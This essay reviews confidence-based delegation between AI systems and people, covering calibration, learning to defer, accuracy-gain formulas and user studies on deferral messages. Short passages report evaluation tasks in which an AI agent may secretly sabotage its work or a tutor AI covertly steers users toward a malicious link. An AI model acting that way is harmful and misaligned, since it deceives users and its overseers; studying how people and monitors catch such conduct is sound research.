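# Interface Design, User Training, Monitoring and Explanations as Conditions for Confidence-Based Delegation to AI

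## Confidence-based delegation and its four conditions

Confidence-based delegation divides decisions between an AI system and a person. The AI answers every case and gives each answer a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the AI's answer stands without human review; otherwise, a person decides. Content moderation on large platforms already works roughly this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

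Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. The AI returns "no pneumonia" for one scan with a confidence of 0.97, and "pneumonia" for another with a confidence of 0.62. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.90, so the first result goes into the patient's file without review, and the second scan goes to a radiologist, who decides it herself. The aim is for her to spend her time on the scans that need her. The hospital also hopes for complementarity, which means that she and the AI together make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

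Calculations of the gain usually assume that the radiologist follows the rule and that she reads the doubtful scans as well as she would without the AI. Both depend on what her screen shows, what she has learned about the AI, what reasons she sees for its answers, and whether anyone checks its work after the first month.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is the AI's own estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its answer is right. If the score meets or exceeds a set threshold, the AI's answer stands and the case is called a kept case. Otherwise, it is called a deferred case.

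Products differ in what they report as "confidence". Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two systems, Laya and Jev, that choose among options written in ordinary language. Jev rescales the probability of its top option so that pure guessing scores 0; with four options, a probability of 0.80 becomes a confidence of 0.73. Laya's "confidence" measures how unevenly the probability is spread over all the options, and with three or more options it can rank two cases in the opposite order from the top probability. A hospital that changed supplier but kept its threshold of 0.90 could therefore end up applying a different rule.

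Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated AI gives answers at 0.8 confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration describes groups of answers and, as Brom points out, gives no information about any single one. A well-calibrated AI's score of 0.97 on a patient's scan therefore means only that the AI is right about roughly 97 in 100 scans with that score. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort answers by confidence into bins (typically 15), find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

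Discrimination is how well the scores separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means perfect separation.

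An AI can have the first property and almost none of the second. Suppose two AIs each read 1,000 scans and get 800 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the hospital sets the threshold at 0.80 for both.

| | AI with poor discrimination | AI with better discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.82 on 500 scans, 0.78 on 500 | 0.95 on 500 scans, 0.65 on 500 |
| Right answers in each half | 410 and 390 | 475 and 325 |
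| Errors among the 500 kept scans | 90 (18%) | 25 (5%) |
| AI errors among the 500 deferred scans | 110 | 175 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.73 |

With the poor discriminator, deferring 500 scans to the radiologist lowers the error rate on the other 500 only from 20% to 18%, even though the confidence scores are calibrated.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two imaginary stock-market models as an extreme example of the difference between calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every forecast a score of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but because its scores are all the same, they can't be used to find its errors. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but scores its right forecasts 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. Both scores are far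 from its true accuracy at those levels, yet an investor who ignores every forecast scored 0.4 never acts on a wrong one. Their measurements on real image classifiers show a milder version of this difference. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold raised the accuracy of its kept answers above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it kept less than half of the images.

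Bad calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer can check how often answers given 0.9 confidence were right and relabel the scale to match. But relabelling does not change the order of the cases, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes that no order-preserving correction can add discrimination that the model lacks. Some corrections even reduce discrimination slightly. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method that calibrated best overall lowered the AUROC in most cases.

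Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by one constant, consistently raised the AUROC of the classifiers they tested. This result is compatible with the previous one, though it looks like the opposite. When a network chooses among many classes, the correction shifts the top probability more for some images than for others, which can change how the images rank by that probability. It cannot change the ranking when there are only two possible answers, so it would not improve the discrimination of a model that reads scans and answers yes or no.

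Choosing the threshold can introduce error. A team usually takes a sample of cases with known answers and picks the lowest threshold at which the cases that pass it reach the promised accuracy, say 95%. Because the threshold was chosen for doing well on that sample, it tends to do worse on the next one. Brom found that thresholds chosen this way fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Those chosen by Learn then Test, a stricter procedure that accepts a threshold only after a statistical test that allows for sampling error, fell short in none. Brom classes this comparison as exploratory, and on newly collected items the stricter rules also failed two times out of six.

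### Delegation and advice

In delegation, the AI's answer stands in the cases that are not passed to a person. In advice, a person sees the AI's answer but decides every case, as a judge does with a risk score. Mozannar and Sontag call AI-assisted decision-making the "reverse setting" of their own because the expert chooses whether to accept the AI's answer, whereas in delegation a rule determines who answers. A person therefore has a chance to catch every wrong answer the AI gives as advice, but in delegation no one sees a wrong answer that has a high confidence score.

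Most of what psychologists and computer scientists know about people working with AI, along with the central terms they use, comes from settings where the AI advises a person. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. An override is when a person replaces the AI's answer with their own, which can be a good or bad decision. Under strict delegation, none of these can happen in a case the AI keeps, because nobody consults a person about it. They become possible if a service lets its staff open kept cases and override them, or if a deferred case reaches a person with the AI's answer attached.

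The second route is well documented. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which showed no animal. 198 online participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 images that an AI had deferred, and saw the AI's prediction with some of them. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with it by 8 percentage points on average, by 11.6 points where participants were unsure of their own judgement and by 4.5 where they were confident. An AI's answer thus influences people in delegation as it does in advice settings, and most strongly when they are in doubt, as they often are on deferred cases. Findings about advice therefore carry over to deferred cases where the screen shows the AI's answer, and to cases the AI keeps but staff can override.

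The size of an effect carries over less well from advice experiments to delegation, because people in a delegation system see only the cases the AI defers. In Bondi and colleagues' test data, the AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Someone who habitually went along with the AI would rarely be wrong across the full set of images but would often be wrong on the deferred ones. An overreliance rate from an advice experiment therefore poorly predicts the rate in a delegation system, even with the same AI and the same staff.

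Research on advice also does not cover the effect of the hand-over itself. Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier work on deferral assumed people judge a deferred case as they would judge it alone. Their experiment contradicts this assumption, because accuracy changed with the deferral message (what the interface tells the person about a deferred case).

### From the reject option to learning to defer

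Confidence-based delegation is older than modern AI. Engineers who built machines to recognise printed characters wanted the machine to set aside what it could not read. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimal rule for doing so, along with the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejected case carries a fixed penalty *c*. If the machine is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should answer when 1 − *p* is at most *c*, or equivalently when *p* is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for using a radiologist's reading is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is 0.90. The calculation needs *p* to be the true probability, so calibration matters to anyone who sets a threshold this way.

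*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) later adopted the term selective classification, also known as selective prediction, for this idea. It described the choice as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the machine keeps, and risk, its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the approach to modern neural networks. The user sets a target error rate, and the method looks for a selection rule that meets it while keeping as many cases as possible.

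*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for an AI to abstain from predicting: ambiguity and novelty. A lung scan is ambiguous if sick and healthy lungs look alike in scans of that kind. It is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, perhaps because a sensor is broken. A rule based on the AI's own confidence suits ambiguous cases but may fail on novel ones, because the confidence score does not necessarily drop when the AI is extrapolating. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter, placed in front of the AI, as the typical tool for novelty.

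All this work assigns a fixed penalty to each rejected case and ignores what happens to it afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that somebody still has to decide the case, and that this person is better at some cases than at others. They imagine an AI that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented form. A confidence rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the AI's uncertain answer. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the loss the person would actually incur on that case, and trains the AI and the hand-over rule on the combined accuracy of the AI and the person. The older approach is a special case of this method, in which the person is equally good at everything.

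Mozannar and Sontag worked out the ideal rule for deferring when accuracy is the only goal. The AI should defer when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the person's. This rule can disagree with a fixed threshold of 0.90. Suppose the AI is right with probability 0.70 on a kind of scan and the radiologist with probability 0.60. The AI would keep the scan under the ideal rule but defer it under the threshold. If the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.97, the reverse would happen.

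Their training method treats "defer" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses, so the AI learns its task and the hand-over rule together. This helps when the AI is a simple model. Suppose the expert is flawless on the larger of two patient groups. A simple model trained on its own has to fit both groups and may fit neither, while one trained jointly with its hand-over rule can defer to the expert on the larger group and fit the smaller one.

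Learning to defer requires records of what the person decided on cases with known answers, whereas a threshold can be used without any information about the radiologist. Both methods also assume that the person's behavior doesn't change. Madras and colleagues tested theirs on simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag assume that the expert's past decisions represent future ones. Neither accounts for a radiologist who becomes more careless or more attentive because an AI has begun to choose her cases.

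### Ibrahim's list

The four conditions come from a short passage in Ibrahim's simulation paper, *Confidence-Based Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (December 2025). Ibrahim applied the threshold rule to a yes-or-no task and found that, at a middling threshold, the human and AI together did better than either alone. He also writes that effective implementation requires "careful attention to interface design, user training, performance monitoring, and explanation integration".

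No people took part in the simulation. The "human" was a formula that returned a probability of being right, so errors such as misreading a screen or forgetting training could not occur. The simulation also applied the rule without exception. Ibrahim acknowledges this and notes that real users may depart from the rule. A clinician might override a confident AI after some bad experiences with it, or accept a doubtful suggestion out of too much trust. But he varied none of the four conditions, so his results cannot show whether, or how much, any of them matters. The conditions are reasonable conjectures in a discussion section, and he asks for user studies of whether people follow the rule and whether cues and feedback help them do so. In his conclusion, he changes the list to user education, interface design and the reliability of the AI's uncertainty estimates.

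The paper is also loose about whether a clinician can override a confident AI. In the rule Ibrahim simulated, a confident answer takes effect with no clinician there to override it. His discussion instead assumes that people can see the cases the AI keeps and step in, which makes the AI's answer closer to advice. Real services come in both forms, and the conditions matter more in the second, where people may or may not follow the AI on each case.

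Ibrahim mostly leaves the reader to work out what each condition is for. Interface design is meant to ensure that people know which cases are theirs to decide and judge them independently, without relying on the AI's low-confidence answers. User training should teach people what the confidence score means and where the AI tends to fail, so that they neither resist the delegation rule nor follow it uncritically. Explanations, which show why the AI gave an answer (through influential features, similar cases or written reasons), are supposed to help people tell wrong answers from right ones. Performance monitoring has to catch drift, a change after launch in the cases or in the AI's accuracy that makes the old threshold wrong. Because nobody routinely reviews the cases the AI keeps, monitoring needs an audit sample, a random draw of those cases that people check.

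## Where the accuracy gain comes from and how it is lost

### The gain formula

Confidence-based delegation changes the result only on deferred cases. On a kept case the AI's answer stands, just as it would if the AI worked alone. Any gain over the AI alone therefore has to come from the cases that go to a person:

gain = share of cases deferred × (human accuracy on deferred cases − AI accuracy on deferred cases)

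Suppose the hospital's AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays and defers 200 of them to a radiologist. The AI would have been right on 120 of the 200, and the radiologist is right on 160. The hospital gets 40 more correct readings, so overall accuracy rises by 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The formula does not include the radiologist's overall accuracy. She could be less accurate than the AI across all 1,000 scans and still add 4 points, or be more accurate and add nothing if her advantage lies entirely in scans that the AI keeps.

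For complementarity, the pair must be more accurate than the radiologist alone as well as the AI alone. The pair's gain over the radiologist is the share of cases the AI keeps, multiplied by how much the AI's accuracy on those cases exceeds hers. The pair beats both only if the AI is more accurate than she is on the scans it keeps and she is more accurate on the ones it defers.

Both formulas give every error the same weight. A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm would have to weight errors by their harm instead of using accuracy, and its best threshold would change.

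### A worked example

In a hypothetical yes-or-no task, a perfectly calibrated AI gives confidence scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The scores start at 0.5 because a lower one would mean that the AI favours the other answer. Its average confidence is 0.75, so alone it is right on 75.0% of cases. The person working with it is right on 71.9% of cases, whatever the AI's confidence.

With a threshold of *t*, the AI defers every case scored between 0.5 and *t*. Those make up 2*t* − 1 of all cases, and the AI's accuracy on them is their average confidence, (0.5 + *t*)/2. The gain is therefore

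(2*t* − 1) × (0.719 − (0.5 + *t*)/2)

Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the AI should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right, so the best threshold here is 0.719. At that threshold, the AI defers 43.8% of cases. The AI would have been right on 61.0% of those cases and the person is right on 71.9%, so deferring raises overall accuracy by 4.8 points, from 75.0% to 79.8%.

For an AI of this kind, the gain at any threshold *t* simplifies to (*h* − 0.5)² − (*t* − *h*)², where *h* is the person's accuracy. The first term is the most the pair can gain, and it shrinks quickly as the person's accuracy falls. A person who is right 65% of the time can add at most 2.3 percentage points, and one who is right 60% of the time can add at most 1. The second term is the loss from setting the threshold above or below *h*, and it is small when the threshold is close to *h*. When *h* is 0.719,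 a threshold of 0.80 reduces the gain by 0.7 points and one of 0.90 reduces it by 3.3. Above 0.938, the pair does worse than the AI alone because the person is deciding many cases that the AI would have handled better.

### Overrides and copied answers

The example assumes that people leave alone the cases the AI keeps and judge the deferred ones themselves. If the AI receives 10,000 cases and uses the best threshold, it keeps 5,620 and defers 4,380. The AI and the people together get 7,980 right, compared with 7,500 for the AI alone.

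Staff in this service can open kept cases, and they replace the AI's answer with their own in a random 30% of them (1,686 cases). The AI is right on 86.0% of these cases and the staff on 71.9%, so the service loses 237 correct answers, or 2.4 points.

The screen also shows the AI's answer on deferred cases, and people copy it on half of them. On those 2,190 cases the pair is only as good as the AI, so it loses another 240 correct answers, half of the original gain. That leaves the pair with about 7,503 correct answers, almost the same as the AI alone. The hospital is paying people to decide thousands of cases for almost no gain in accuracy, even though the AI, its calibration and the threshold are as good as before.

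With both kinds of behaviour included, the formula becomes

gain = share deferred × (1 − share copied) × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on deferred cases) − share kept × share overridden × (AI accuracy − human accuracy on overridden cases)

Random overriding and random copying are neutral assumptions, and real people can do better or worse than random. If a radiologist opens only the kept scans that the AI got wrong, the last bracket is negative and her overrides add accuracy. Copying the AI also helps if she does it only when her own reading would have been wrong. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, people relied on the AI most when they were unsure of themselves, which helps only if the AI is more accurate than they are on those images.

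Each of Ibrahim's four conditions acts on particular terms:

| Condition | Terms it acts on | How it can raise the gain | How it can lower the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface design | Share copied, share overridden, human accuracy on deferred cases | Hides the AI's answer on deferred cases | Puts a doubtful answer in front of the person who should judge afresh |
| User training | Share overridden, share copied, human accuracy on deferred cases | Teaches staff where the AI tends to fail | Leaves staff with too much or too little faith in the AI |
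| Explanations | Which answers people copy or override | Help people recognise a wrong answer | Make wrong answers more convincing |
| Performance monitoring | The threshold, and through it the share deferred | Shows when accuracy on kept or deferred cases has changed | Misses drift, so that the threshold no longer fits |

Monitoring supplies the numbers that go into the formula. Without them, a service cannot know whether it has gained any accuracy. Unlike the other three conditions, monitoring does not help with the case on the screen.

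### Checking Ibrahim's simulation

The 71.9% in the worked example is the simulated person's score in Ibrahim's simulation. The AI alone scored 77.7%, and the pair scored 84.1% at a threshold of 0.70. That gain of 6.4 points over the AI alone is larger than the gain in the worked example.

He set the person's chance of being right at 0.95 − 0.3*c*, where *c* is the person's own confidence, so more confident answers are less accurate. He also made the person's confidence and accuracy independent of the AI's. The person's accuracy is therefore 71.9% at every level of AI confidence, as in the worked example, so anyone can work backwards from his published figures. The last two columns below give the AI accuracy that would be needed to produce those figures.

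| Threshold | Worked example: cases kept, pair's accuracy | Ibrahim: cases kept, pair's accuracy | AI accuracy needed on kept cases | AI accuracy needed on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80%, 78.4% | 90%, 82.0% | 83% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 60%, 79.8% | 75%, 84.1% | 88% | 46% |
| 0.80 | 40%, 79.1% | 50%, 83.0% | 94% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 20%, 76.5% | 25%, 79.0% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 10%, 74.5% | 10%, 76.0% | 113% | 74% |

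At a threshold of 0.95, the figures are impossible. The AI keeps 10% of cases and the person decides 90%. Even if the AI never made a mistake, the pair would score 74.7% (0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 71.9), which is below the published 76.0%. Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Ibrahim ran tens of thousands of simulated cases at each threshold, enough to keep random error to a few tenths of a point.

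The headline result at 0.70 is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim's description of the scores as calibrated. The deferred cases have scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so the AI should be right on 50% to 70% of them, but the result requires it to be right on only 46%. At 0.60, the AI would have to be right on 29% of the deferred cases.

His inputs also conflict. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, as he states, a calibrated AI is right 75.0% of the time, not 77.7%, and at a threshold of 0.70 it keeps 60% of cases, not 75%. His description could also mean that every AI answer has the same 77.7% chance of being right, whatever its confidence. But then any deferral to a person who is right 71.9% of the time would lower accuracy.

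The model Ibrahim describes cannot produce the published figures. The worked example does have the same general shape as his curve, with accuracy rising to a peak at a middling threshold and then falling. Its peak is 4.8 points above the accuracy of the AI alone, and it still depends on his assumption of independence.

### Errors on different cases

It is generous to assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. A blurred X-ray is hard for both the AI and the radiologist, so her accuracy on deferred scans will often be lower than her average. Suppose the person in the worked example is right on 80.4% of the cases the AI keeps and 61.0% of those it defers. Her overall accuracy is still 71.9%, but she is now only as accurate as the AI on the deferred cases, so the gain is zero. Ibrahim acknowledges that delegation may offer little when the person's errors and the AI's overlap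 heavily.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two quantities that determine the accuracy gain from delegation. The opportunity is the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and the risk is the share where the AI is right and the person is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, accuracy is the same whoever decides. The gain is therefore the opportunity among the deferred cases minus the risk among them.

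In the worked example, the person corrects 1,230 AI errors among the 4,380 deferred cases but gets wrong 750 that the AI had right, for a net gain of 480 correct answers. A perfect rule would defer only the cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. If their errors are independent, there are about 1,800 such cases in the full 10,000, and deferring them would raise accuracy to 93.0%. A confidence threshold achieves roughly a quarter of this gain. It separates out groups of cases in which the AI is often wrong, but it can't distinguish the cases within a group that the person will get right.

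A hospital can count both the opportunity and the risk before it turns on delegation. It needs a sample of scans with known diagnoses, the AI's answers and confidence scores for those scans, and its radiologists' readings of them, made without seeing the AI's output. If the risk is as large as the opportunity among scans with scores below the proposed threshold, sending those scans to a radiologist will not raise accuracy.

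*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives mathematical conditions that the correlation between human and AI errors must meet for human-AI collaboration to help, and finds them surprisingly strict. Current models did not meet these conditions on several sets of real forecasting questions, and prompts meant to make a model err on different questions from people had limited effect.

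### A gain in fact-checking

The most favourable evidence from people comes from an earlier fact-checking experiment, which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* as the closest result to their own. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to ordinary users was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence. Raters recruited online judged the same sentences, and specially trained raters supplied the reference answers.

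The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of the online raters on 80.6%. A threshold of 0.62 sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, a difference of 10.8 points. The formula therefore gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, which matches the pair's actual score of 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it, which tends to overstate the gain.

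They then tried to raise human accuracy on the doubtful sentences by showing people some of the AI's work. Showing only the search results and selected quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence made people less accurate than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. A further round with the quotations was open to people who had already practised the task. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the AI and raters together reached 91.3% accuracy.

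Some time later, the same pool of raters had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Unassisted people and the AI together scored 90.3%, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the deferred sentences. The display that works best for new staff may therefore be wrong for them after a few months.

### A much smaller gain across varied tasks

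Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain extends beyond fact-checking, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual look-ups, reasoning over long texts and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer as the AI's answer and the average confidence it stated for that answer, after recalibration, as its score. At least three of 420 people recruited online also answered each question, and the main analysis used their majority vote. The researchers left out one source on which the AI was almost always right, set their thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952.

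The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions and people on 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952. Three of the four came from one source, FACTS Search, whose questions people can answer by looking things up. Reaching 69.3% required rules that used people's confidence as well as the AI's, and a service could learn people's confidence only by asking them first. A threshold on the AI's confidence alone reached 69.2%.

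There was little accuracy to gain because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Given the accuracy of each, that figure would have been about 15% if their errors had been unrelated. Confidence scores were also poor at identifying the questions where people could help. On the 122 test questions with the lowest AI confidence for their source, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 35.2%, so deferring all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. The exception was FACTS Search, where people got 9 of the 20 low-confidence questions right and the AI got 6. That difference accounts for the three extra answers.

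Confidence was worst at separating the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones on the deception tasks, in which people and the AI read conversations and decided whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues computed confidence in 39 ways, and on these tasks every one had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. In one set of transcripts, where an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its assignment, GPT-5-mini was highly confident and still wrong about 40% of the time, so a confidence threshold would have left those cases to the AI.

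Yet people and the AI differed most on these tasks. In Hidden Agenda, a set of 100 conversations with a tutor that may have a secret aim, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. Those that only the AI caught involved technical threats, such as disguised links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each type of threat to whichever is better at catching it. This is closer to learning to defer than to a confidence threshold, and there were too few disagreements to establish that it would work.

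### Help on the doubtful cases

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In the first, top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own answer. Individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions on which the AI was right, where human accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Accepting correct answers reduces the risk that a person replaces them with wrong ones, but the pair can at best match the AI on those questions, because the AI was already right. On the full test set, the best pair with top-2 assistance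 scored 69.3%, the same as without it, even though human accuracy had risen by ten points.

The second kind, subtask delegation, broke each question into about nine smaller ones. The AI answered those on which its confidence was at least 0.8, passed the rest, about a fifth, to a person, and then assembled a final answer. This helped when a question was a chain of separate facts. On FACTS Search, accuracy was 55%, against 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the AI alone. On the deception tasks, the method's accuracy was zero. In one of them, a gardening tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, but the AI divided the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across all the low-confidence questions, the majority vote under this method was right 29.5% of the time, below the 35.2% for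 people without help.

The study cannot show that the true gain is zero. Xu and colleagues had calculated beforehand that they would need 1,500 questions to detect an effect as large as the one in the fact-checking experiment. With 952 test questions and an effect of 0.4 points, they put the power of the test at 5.4%, barely above the usual 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The study also tested only one AI, and its participants were lay people, some of whom faced graduate-level science questions. A radiologist reading X-rays might well correct more of an AI's errors than a member of the public answering questions about organic chemistry. The experiment is more relevant to services that hand doubtful cases to non-specialists, as some content moderation services do.

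### Near-equal partners

The AI's large lead in accuracy could explain much of that result, since people who are 19 points less accurate on average will seldom be the better judges. Shi and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, largely removed this gap by choosing 3,957 items on which people and the AI both make many mistakes. All the items involved checking the behaviour or answers of AI systems. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%.

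The opportunity was larger, at 12.7% of items, and the risk was 15.5%. A rule that always picked the right side when either was right would have scored 78.0%. People were also better partners for an AI than a second AI was. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, but at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so the two models failed on the same items more often.

Real rules achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, correction and partner, each with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two partners alone. The models' stated confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But a delegation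 rule also has to find the wrong answers that a person would correct, and this evidence suggests that is harder.

The shortage was worse with assistance. One group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores, a design meant to discourage people from simply following the AI's first choice. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. It rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong, which cuts the opportunity from 12.7% of all items to about 7%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the change. But the fact-checking experiment found the same pattern when people saw the AI's verdict along with its reasons. They followed the AI more closely and corrected fewer of its mistakes.

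## Interface design

When the AI defers a scan to a radiologist, the interface can show the scan alone, or add a note that the AI deferred, the answer the AI was unsure about, or both. Designers also have to decide what staff see if they open a scan the AI kept, and whether staff can change the confidence threshold for deferral.

### The deferral message

Bondi and colleagues compared four message conditions on their camera-trap images, and each participant judged 20 deferred images in each condition. The images came with no message, with "AI model deferred", with the AI's prediction, or with both, as in "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present".

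| Participants' accuracy | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Note that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two figures for hidden predictions are as published. The other two are calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues give for images with and without each piece of information.

The note on its own raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more. They did not measure how long people spent on each image, so this explanation is a guess. Adding the prediction lowered accuracy by two or three points, with or without the note.

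Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions changed participants' answers more than correct ones did. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the AI had right and fell by 8.7 points on images it had wrong. Without seeing any prediction, participants already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the images it had right but only 44.9% of those it had wrong, so there were more answers for a wrong prediction to change.

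The net effect of showing the prediction depends on how often the AI is right on deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would break even where the AI was right on 63% of deferred images. At 57.7%, the AI's actual accuracy on all the images it deferred, showing it would lower accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Even above 63%, there is little reason to defer the images and show predictions, because people judging such a mix without the prediction would be right on only about 60%, so the AI should have kept those images.

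The experiment probably exaggerates the harm for another reason. Nine of the AI's ten predictions in the practice round were right, but half of those in the test were wrong, and participants weren't told that every test image was one the AI had deferred. Staff who knew that the AI does badly on the cases it defers to them might give its predictions less weight.

Even a helpful message can make little difference to a service's overall accuracy, because it affects only the deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred 1% of images, so a 3.5-point improvement on those images raises total accuracy by about 0.035 points. They estimate that the system would send people about 1,000 of 109,000 images a month, so the improvement would mean about 35 more images classified correctly. The labour saving is far larger, with people spending at most three hours on the images instead of 302. In a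 hospital that deferred 20% of its scans, the same improvement would raise total accuracy by 0.7 points.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. The deferral note helped both, but it interacted with the prediction somewhat differently than it had for the online participants.

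### One answer hidden among several

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested deferral on patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (shortness of breath). Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of them, so each case called for three decisions, whereas a camera-trap image needs only one.

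The 259 participants were clinicians from nine US states who regularly treat such patients. Each reviewed written cases of nine real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 meaning the condition was likely. A randomly selected group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that would probably mislead them. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses and used them to decide which scores to hide, so about nine in ten of the hidden scores were wrong.

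The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was on this list of misleading scores. The last four rows group the clinicians by whether they had used a clinical decision support tool before.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
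| Correct decisions, earlier users (78 people) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct decisions, others (181 people) | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed, earlier users | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Needed treatments missed, others | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Misleading scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Deferring by hiding these scores brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments, which stayed 11 points above their level without AI.

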